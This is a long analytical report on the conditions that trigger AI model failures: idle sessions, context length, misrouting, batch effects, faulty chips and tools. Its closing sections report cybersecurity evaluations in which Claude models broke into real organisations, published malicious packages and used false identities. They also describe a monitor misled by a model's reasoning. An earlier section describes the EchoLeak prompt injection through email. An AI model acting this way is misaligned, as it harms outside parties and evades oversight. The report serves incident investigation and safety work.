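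Anthropic's staff could not at first reproduce the idle-session bug. Some were using internal versions, and an internal experiment with message queuing interfered with their attempts. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Presumably few of those tests resumed a session that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

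Whether a person is watching affects both exposure and detection. A continuous unattended job would rarely sit idle for an hour, so it was probably less exposed to this bug than a session with a programmer who takes breaks. But a user quoted by InfoQ, writing about a different quality problem in Claude Code, points out that people working interactively notice a drop in quality and can correct it, while in an automated pipeline it may stay hidden until several tasks later. An operator that runs unattended jobs should therefore give less weight to a lack of complaints.

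### Long conversations and safeguards

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI did not say how many messages this takes.

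Two later updates report progress but still give no threshold. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. It chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the result does not show the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Without the starting rates, these figures do not show how often the model still fails.

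The 2026 update also describes risks that build up over several chats. ChatGPT can now carry short safety notes between chats in rare, serious cases. Counting the messages in the current chat would not detect this kind of risk.

A longer session can also produce more failures simply because the model has more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. If a model has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, the probability of at least one harmful action is 0.2% over 20 steps and 39% over 5,000. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly notes that the persistence of models that work for long periods gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. To show that length itself triggers the failure, an investigator has to compare failure rates per turn early and late in the conversation.

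Some evidence suggests that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged suicidal statements less reliably the later they appeared in the conversation.

Peart and colleagues' own experiment held the conversation length constant and varied when the user gave warning signs. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, along with five cues suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The user gave all five cues in the last message in one version, and one cue at each of turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 in the other. Two of the support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each case,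 and a language model graded the replies at turn 21. The table shows how many replies met the support workers' standard.

| Model | All cues in one message | Cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Both versions had the same number of turns, so length cannot explain the gap. The models did worse when they had to connect small signs from different parts of the conversation. The support workers hardly changed their expectations between the two versions.

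The standard behind GPT-5.5's 3% was demanding, so the figure makes the model look worse than it was. In 71% of its conversations with scattered cues, the model at least suggested that the user might want support. Peart and colleagues tested the models through an API, with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off. The figures may not apply to ChatGPT, which adds system prompts, classifiers and memory. They are more relevant to an operator that builds a study helper or a recipe assistant on a bare API and assumes that the model will notice a user in distress.

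### Context length and the number of turns

For ordinary errors, researchers often measure length as the number of tokens in the context, which is everything the model receives when it produces an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Most models also invented more answers about things not in the documents, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4% to 12.4%.

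The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build web pages over several turns, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled contexts over 100,000 tokens fairly well, while Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse in later turns. Shortening the context improved Claude 4 Sonnet's results on 12 dialogues, but it still did much worse than when it received the whole task in one turn.

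A model can fail in a conversation even when the context is short. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a likely reason, based on more than 200,000 simulated conversations by Laban and colleagues (2025). The models made assumptions before they had all the requirements, and often failed to abandon them when the user supplied the rest. The useful measure here is how many messages the user takes to state the requirements.

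The failure rate also depends on what users ask for. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 programming tasks, each with requirements that changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier. The losses were concentrated in requests to add error handling or accept a wider range of inputs, and later turns rarely repaired them. An operator whose users mostly ask for these changes should expect more failures than one whose users have equally long sessions but make different requests.

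A long task does not always produce a long context, because many harnesses shorten the history during the task. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol summarise their work and start a fresh conversation whenever the context approached a limit, set between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. On six benchmarks of long tasks, accuracy ranged from about 4 points below to about 6 points above that of the same model with its full history.

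Few of the runs had long contexts, so this result doesn't establish that long contexts are harmless in long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the median run with full history peaked at only 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol. A failure that appeared only in the rare run of 170,000 tokens would barely change the average.

Belcak and colleagues also tested tasks with very long inputs. They stored the input in files and let the model read the parts it needed, instead of putting everything into the context. Accuracy rose by up to 40 points for Opus 4.5 and 31 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Part of Opus 4.5's gain presumably came from inputs that did not fit in its context, since it can take only 200,000 tokens and some inputs were 500,000 or longer.

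Summaries lose information, and a summary of a summary loses more. The number of times a harness has summarised a conversation can therefore itself be a condition that exposes a failure. A later section describes this for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

### Turning "long sessions" into a threshold

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot gave strange answers in long conversations, which Search Engine Journal described as those with 15 or more questions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a session limit that was crude but easy to check. Users could have 5 turns per session, each consisting of one question and one reply, and 50 turns per day. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Within days, it raised the limits to 6 and 60 (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

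Getting such a number starts with deciding what "long" refers to. The three invented sessions below are each long in a different way.

| | Programmer who takes a lunch break | Unattended overnight job | Lawyer reading one contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 3 hours | 9 hours | 10 minutes |
| User messages | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Longest pause | 75 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Largest context, in tokens | 60,000 | 45,000 | 130,000 |
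| Summaries made by the harness | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Only the programmer would have met the trigger of the Claude Code bug, and only the lawyer would meet the 100,000-token trigger of the hypothetical memory fault from earlier sections. A warning about "long sessions" would instead worry the operator of the overnight job, which most people would call the longest. Users of the Patriot missile system had a similar problem in 1991, when a warning about long run times didn't specify how long was too long.

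An investigator can calculate each of these quantities for sessions that failed and similar sessions that did not, and see which best separates the two groups. Several of these quantities tend to rise together, so the next step is to change one at a time. For example, a tester can leave a short session idle for 70 minutes, and separately run a long session without a pause.

Finding the threshold is simplest when the failure starts abruptly. Suppose the developer in the invented case has seen the memory fault at 128,000 tokens but not at 64,000. It tests the midpoint, 96,000, and then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range. Six rounds narrow the range to 1,000 tokens. If the fault causes a failure in 1 of 100 conversations above the threshold, each round needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. On busy servers, where the rate is 1 in 10, about 30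 trials are enough. A round that misses the fault by chance would make the estimate too high, so the developer should publish a somewhat lower figure.

Many failures become gradually more common as the context grows, with no sharp threshold. The developer then has to choose an acceptable failure rate and look for the length at which the model exceeds it. Jarmak defines effective context length this way, as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a defined workload. If the standard is a failure rate below 2%, for example, the developer needs at least 150 trials without a failure at a given length, by the rule of three.

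Jarmak recommends testing the same tasks at several context sizes, lengthening them with realistic material such as neighbouring files and test output. The model version, settings and harness stay fixed, and each size needs repeated runs. Among the tasks a deployment must perform reliably, the one that fails at the shortest context sets the limit. A model may still find facts at a length where its code changes have already started to fail.

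The operating limit should be lower than the measured one, with a wider margin where failures are costly or hard to detect. Context grows during a task as the model reads files and test results, so the operator has to log the largest context each session reaches rather than check only the opening prompt. The operator can then calculate the share of requests above the limit and use it in the exposure formula. Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any significant change to the model, workload or harness, since each can move the threshold.

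## Load, routing and hardware

An operator can measure session length and context size, but it usually cannot tell which server handled a request, which other requests shared that server's processors, or what type of chip ran the computation. These hidden conditions can also trigger failures, so two operators who use a model in the same way may see very different failure rates.

Users of Claude encountered several of these conditions in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces their complaints to three bugs in its serving systems. Anthropic offered Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It ran the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

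| Bug | Dates in 2025 | Models | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix fully rolled out by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | All three services, at very different rates |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | TPU servers behind Anthropic's API |
| Compiler bug in token selection | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | TPU servers behind Anthropic's API |

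### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there, although Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

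About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. If each message were routed independently, someone who sent 44 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, even at the initial rate of 0.8%.

The messages were not independent, however. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 conversations have 50 messages each, and 0.8% of all messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the errors fall at random, about 330 conversations contain at least one, and most of those contain only one or two. If routing is completely sticky from the first message, 8 conversations are misrouted throughout and the other 992 are unaffected. The expected number of misrouted messages is the same, but the earlier formula for the chance of at least one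 failure doesn't apply to sticky routing because it assumes independent requests.

Exposure also depended on where the customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, but affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. A Vertex AI customer who reported no problems and a Claude Code user who reported poor responses one afternoon were probably both right.

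Anthropic states that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, though some users had suspected that it did. On 29 August, a load-balancing change exposed many more people to a fault that had existed since 5 August. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because the change could have that effect without anyone choosing a worse model for busy hours and without a rise in total demand.

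InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as writing that the company also had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. These problems made the complaints harder to interpret, because a customer who remembered poor service at busy times that summer could have been describing one of them.

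### Corrupted tokens and a compiler bug

The token corruption began when Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the TPU servers behind its API. A feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should rarely appear. An answer to an English question might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI were unaffected, so a bad response from either service must have had another cause.

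The compiler bug had a much narrower trigger. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and then draws at random from the most probable ones. A large model is spread over many TPU chips, so finding the most probable candidates requires coordination between chips. The fault came to light in stages:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. It added a workaround.
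2. Engineers later found the cause. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into chip instructions) converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token could drop out.
3. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround.
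4. The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

A batch is the group of requests that a processor handles together. Its size usually depends on how many requests arrive at the same time, so other customers' traffic could determine whether a prompt failed. The result also changed with the operations that ran before and after, and with whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so inspecting the fault could remove its trigger. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of fault elusive.

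Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. It then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens. It warns that this may slightly change which tokens fall near the cut-off, and that a few users may need to adjust their settings. An operator comparing results before and after a repair can therefore expect small differences unrelated to the original failure.

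Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This should help detect misrouting, which a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss.

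### How batch size changes an answer

Batch size can change a model's output even when the software has no bug. At temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different answers, even though the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes this mainly to changes in batch size.

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

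A language model performs enormous numbers of such sums. Other people's requests can affect their order as follows:

1. The server groups the requests that are waiting into a batch. The batch is larger when the server is busy.
2. For each operation, a small program called a kernel divides the work among the chip's cores. With a large batch, each core can calculate a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results.
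3. The different split changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding.
4. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the other one may come out ahead.
5. The model reads its own output as it writes, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

The user sees variation in a model's answers because the other requests in the batch change. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it gives exactly the same answers. Many engineers had instead blamed cores finishing in an unpredictable order, with the chip adding their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels that produce a model's answers generally don't work this way.

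How the server divides a single long request can have a similar effect. The server may process a prompt all at once or in pieces, and may reuse stored results for the part it has already processed. The rounding can differ between these cases unless the kernel adds numbers in the same order in all of them.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

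Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment shows variation, not a loss of quality. There is no obvious reason why rounding in a large batch should give worse answers on average than rounding in a small one. The compiler bug at Anthropic was different because it made the software return wrong candidates at some batch sizes. An investigator who finds that answers vary with load still has to check whether they also get worse.

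Ordinary batch effects complicate attempts to reproduce a failure. If an engineer replays a failed prompt once at temperature zero on a quiet test server, the model may answer correctly because the batch is smaller. Twenty replays would be better but could still miss the failure. In the Feynman experiment, a sample of 20 answers had only about a 15% chance of including the rarer birthplace.

### The cost of removing the variation

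Later work accepts this account and tries to make the remedy more efficient. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on kernels written by AI agents, separates the effect of batch size from two other sources of variation: cores that add results in order of arrival, which it calls uncommon in current language models, and changes in hardware or software. In its example code, the batch size determines how many pieces a kernel splits a sum into. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still lists kernels that depend on the order of arrival as a source of variation, and argues that the overall effect on answers is more than cosmetic.

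The fixed-order kernels are slower. On a smaller model, they raised the time Thinking Machines Lab needed for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds. The open-source serving program SGLang has since added a deterministic mode based on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). But in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer forced the ten others in its batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests this slowdown may explain why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

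*CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to a fixed size so that the kernel splits its sums the same way each time. A request's result then only has to be unaffected by its position in the batch and the content of its neighbours, a weaker requirement that many fast kernels already meet. An operator that runs open weights on its own servers can use such methods to hold batch effects constant while it looks for another trigger, but an operator that rents a model can do so only if the provider offers a deterministic mode.

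### Older evidence on workload and failure

Engineers studied how load affects failures long before servers batched requests for language models. In the early 1980s, Castillo and Siewiorek modelled how computer crashes depended on workload. *A Summary of Fault Tolerant Computing Research at Carnegie-Mellon University* (Siewiorek, 1984) shows that a disk's usage and its failures followed similar curves over the day.

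Their model assumed that a fault is much more likely to crash the computer while operating system code is running than while a user's program is. Heavy use makes the operating system run more, so the same fault is more likely to do serious damage. Siewiorek reports that the model matched the crash data very well. A daily curve is weak evidence by itself, though, because other things, such as which jobs people run, also change between day and night.

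Two studies at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center measured load more directly. Rossetti and Iyer (1982), in *Software Related Failures on the IBM 3081*, monitored a mainframe that had about 150 simultaneous users from March 1981 to April 1982. They matched each failure with the average workload in the hour before it and identified 108 failures that involved software.

Rossetti and Iyer divided the number of failures at each load level by how often the computer ran at that level. Raw counts would have been misleading, because a computer that is busy most of the day will have most of its failures while busy. They compare this with car accidents, which are more common at 55 miles an hour than at 150 only because so few people drive at 150.

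The risk of failure rose steeply with input and output operations and with the work that users' programs demanded of the operating system. It did not rise with total processor use, which was close to its maximum most of the time. *Effect of system workload on operating system reliability*, a later study of the same type of mainframe, also found no strong correlation between failures and total processor use. It concluded that reliability measurements are representative only if they take workload into account.

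The causes of individual crashes help explain the pattern. One component of the monitoring system had a table with room for only 250 users and failed when more logged on, so the computer lost some of its monitoring just as use peaked. Another crash occurred because someone paused for a long time between typing a username and a password. Other users changed their passwords in the meantime, and the login program then used an outdated memory location. Heavy and varied use makes such combinations of events more likely, and also runs code that nobody has tried before.

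The average time between software failures rose from 68 hours in the first months to 110 hours in the later ones, even though the computer was reaching its peak load more often by then. Presumably engineers were removing bugs faster than the extra load exposed them. An operator comparing this month's failures with last month's will likewise have trouble separating the effect of load from the effect of software changes if both have changed.

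Iyer and Rossetti (1983), in *A Real-Time Systems Symposium Preprint*, examined 507 processor-related errors on two older mainframes over three years and judged 85 of them to be permanent, mostly in main memory. These errors also became more likely with heavier interactive use. The researchers doubted that heavy use was simply revealing existing damage sooner. A faulty memory cell can go unnoticed until a program reads it, but they thought this delay was too short to explain the result. Even at the lowest rate of use, the computer moved most sections of memory within about 20 minutes, while the workload took about an hour to change substantially.

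The size of the effect is less certain than the paper's graphs suggest. Its measure of risk divides the probability of an error at a given load by the probability that the load reaches that level or higher. Suppose a computer spends equal time at ten load levels and has an error in 1 of 1,000 intervals at every level. The measure is 0.001 (0.001 divided by 1) at the lowest level and 0.01 (0.001 divided by 0.1) at the highest, a tenfold rise even though load has no effect. The 1982 study uses a similar formula and may have the same problem. In both studies the simpler error rates also tend to be higher at higher loads, so some relationship probably exists, but its steepness is doubtful. Iyer and Rossetti caution that their statistics are not proof.

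These studies suggest that "busy" is too vague a condition to investigate in an AI service. If a provider keeps its chips almost fully occupied, processor use will barely differ between hours with many failures and hours with few. Batch size, queue length and free memory are more likely to differ, and each corresponds to a change in what the serving software does.

### Chips that miscalculate without warning

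The errors in the 1983 study left records because the hardware detected them. A chip can also return a wrong result without recording anything, as the Pentium did. The Pentium's fault was in the design, so every chip of that version had it. If damage or a manufacturing defect affects only one chip, others of the same type work correctly, so the model number does not show who is exposed.

Automatic checks do not catch every fault. Iyer and Rossetti mention an experiment by Lala in which engineers deliberately inserted faults into a computer, which failed to detect just under 20% of them. Most of the undetected faults were in unused circuits or on signals that never changed, so they did no harm at the time, but a different task could use those circuits.

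Routing affects how often an operator is exposed to a faulty processor. Suppose a provider has 2,000 processors, and one of them corrupts 1% of the answers it produces. If the provider spreads requests evenly, 1 answer in 200,000 is corrupt, and an operator with 1,000 requests a day should expect one about every 200 days. If sticky routing keeps a long-running agent on the faulty processor, 1 in 100 of that agent's answers will be corrupt. The provider could find the processor by grouping failures by machine, but only if its logs record which machine handled each request.

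Operators that run their own hardware can check for faulty chips more directly, by running the same software on the same batch on two chips of the same type. With suitable kernels, the numerical outputs should be identical. If they repeatedly differ, one of the chips may be faulty. If the batches differ, ordinary rounding would also change the outputs, so the comparison does not work.

### The same weights from different providers

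When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can serve the model. Each company chooses the chips, serving software, number formats and method of selecting tokens, and each of these choices can introduce a fault or remove one. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a single multiplication can give a different result on another type of GPU or version of the software.

Exposure to a failure can vary widely between platforms, even for a closed model whose developer tries to keep quality equal everywhere. During Anthropic's misrouting bug, the peak rate of misrouting on Anthropic's own service was almost 90 times the peak on Bedrock. This ratio is rough because the first figure covers only the worst hour and the second may cover a longer period. Services that run open weights could plausibly differ more, because the independent companies behind them need not follow a shared standard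 for keeping quality equal.

Changing providers therefore means changing platforms, and the operator then has to check again for any failures it had ruled out.

### What an operator can test from outside

An operator that rents a model cannot read the provider's routing logs, but it can test whether results depend on time or platform. It needs a fixed set of prompts with answers that a program can check. It should send them repeatedly with the same settings, at busy and quiet hours, through each service it uses. Each test should start a new conversation, because sticky routing may send 50 follow-ups to the same server, where they would reveal little more than one.

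The number of tests needed depends on how rare the condition is. The table uses Anthropic's misrouting rates and assumes that each new conversation is routed independently.

| Service and period | Requests misrouted | New conversations needed for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Anthropic's own service, early August | 0.8% | 373 |
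| Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Vertex AI | 0.0004% | About 749,000 |

These numbers are minimums, because the wrong server may still give a good answer. An operator using Anthropic's own service could have noticed the problem with a modest test during the worst hour. An operator using Vertex AI would have needed far more tests than most operators would pay for, but would have had little reason to worry.

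Some symptoms are easier to find in ordinary traffic than with test prompts. A program can scan every answer for characters from scripts the request doesn't call for, or check whether generated code compiles. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the token corruption. An operator can run a similar check without knowing anything about the chips.

Repeating one prompt at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab did, shows how much a service's answers vary, but not whether they get worse. To find that out, the operator should compare the share of wrong answers at different times. It should also record where the answers first diverge. An operator that runs the model itself can also vary the batch size while keeping everything else fixed. On a rented service, the time of day is only a rough substitute for batch size, because the provider may add servers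 when demand rises and so keep batches the same size.

These tests can give the developer an exact date, a platform and a failure rate to compare with its record of changes, though none of them identifies the faulty layer. A report that Sonnet 4 had become worse on Anthropic's API on 29 August, but not on Vertex AI, would have pointed much more directly to that day's load-balancing change than a complaint that Claude seemed less intelligent.

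## Tools, network access and instructions

Failures can also depend on an agent's task, the tools it can use and the information it receives. Operators choose most of these conditions and can usually look them up, unlike batch sizes or routing, but are sometimes mistaken about them.

Ezell and colleagues call these conditions contextual factors and divide them into three groups:

- **Task:** the request is ambiguous, conflicts with other instructions, or needs more time, money or computing power than the agent has.
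- **Tools:** a tool is unavailable, outdated or insecure, hides its errors from the agent, or gives the agent more access than the task needs. In one case, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left it unusable.
- **Information:** the agent can't get the information it needs, or receives something unclear, false or malicious.

Logs of an agent's inputs and outputs show many of these conditions, but not all. For example, a browser agent's log may show every page the agent visited, but not that the user accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer details that only they can see, such as the permissions they gave the agent.

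EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, is an example of how the factors combine. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The fault was in the harness, which filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The trigger was the email, so a company could have judged its exposure by checking whether Copilot could read messages from outsiders. It would have struggled to define the trigger more narrowly, because little is known about which malicious emails work.

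### Security tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve secret information, the flag, from a machine on a fictional organisation's network.

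| Model | Situation before it left the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the flag on the intended target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | It lost access to the company's system |
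| Mythos 5 | It had read a document that suggested a way into the target | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target had shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It identified the company as real and stopped |

The endings for Opus 4.7 describe the run that Anthropic studied most closely. All four incidents had the following conditions in common:

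1. A misconfiguration left a path open to the internet.
2. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access.
3. The prompt did not specify which systems the model could attack.
4. The same outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment, as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports.

Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that it includes in its released models, as is standard in tests of this kind. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In three of the incidents, the model had run out of ways to complete the task as intended. Anthropic is unsure whether the route Mythos 5 took was part of the exercise's design.

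In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had been given false information and had arguably reasonable grounds to treat real systems as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly.

Harm to outsiders therefore required two faults, the open path in the test environment and the models' behaviour. The open path affects only deployments that use Irregular's environment, while the behaviour affects any deployment where the models can reach systems they should leave alone.

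### Searching for other affected runs

Anthropic started looking for such incidents because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review two days later and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents within a day.

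Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to find the intrusions, because the two affected organisations it had reached by the time of the announcement had not noticed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time, and had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A security researcher quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026) called the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning.

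The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The failure rate could be far higher among runs with an open path to the internet and a blocked task, because the total includes runs in which internet access was only a possibility.

The first review was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the material because there was so much of it, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that Anthropic had asked to investigate. It contained the fourth incident, from January.

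Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that contained signs of the condition, such as public internet addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful behaviour. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

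Finding all four is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test of the scan's reliability. A scan with only a 47% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, so unfamiliar incidents may be harder to find.

The model's own reasoning can also mislead a search. When Anthropic ran a separate monitor on the transcripts, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model, because the monitor caught that incident only from what the model had written about the harm. A search should therefore examine each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

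OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error at Irregular had also connected its agents to the internet, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari mentions a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

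When several developers share a supplier, the supplier can best list who is exposed, because each developer can search only its own transcripts and may not know that the others have used the same environment.

### A similar failure without the false prompt

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related failure in tests between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the internet access was deliberate here, because AISI tests models with open access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to push for it to be accepted, but the developer refused it.

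Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If those 43 were all of Mythos 5's runs, the other six models took such actions in 1 of 79 runs combined. The counts are small, but they suggest that the rate of unsanctioned actions depended heavily on the model, even when every model had internet access.

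AISI's tests also help rule out some candidate triggers. AISI did not use the environment from the misconfigured Irregular tests, and it permitted internet access. The prompt set at least some limits, since OpenAI told reporters that its model's two unsanctioned actions were uses of the internet that the prompt prohibited. A model can therefore attack outsiders without being told anything false about its internet access.

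### Editing the transcripts

To separate the remaining candidates, Anthropic ran resampling experiments on the incident transcripts:

1. Researchers cut a transcript just before an important decision.
2. They edit the evidence or instructions that the model has received.
3. They run the model repeatedly from that point. If a run continues for several turns, another Claude model simulates the results of its tool calls.
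4. A language model grades whether each run includes the harmful action.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it had too little evidence that the internet was real. Researchers added details such as genuine-looking security certificates when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, roughly the same share as without the added details.

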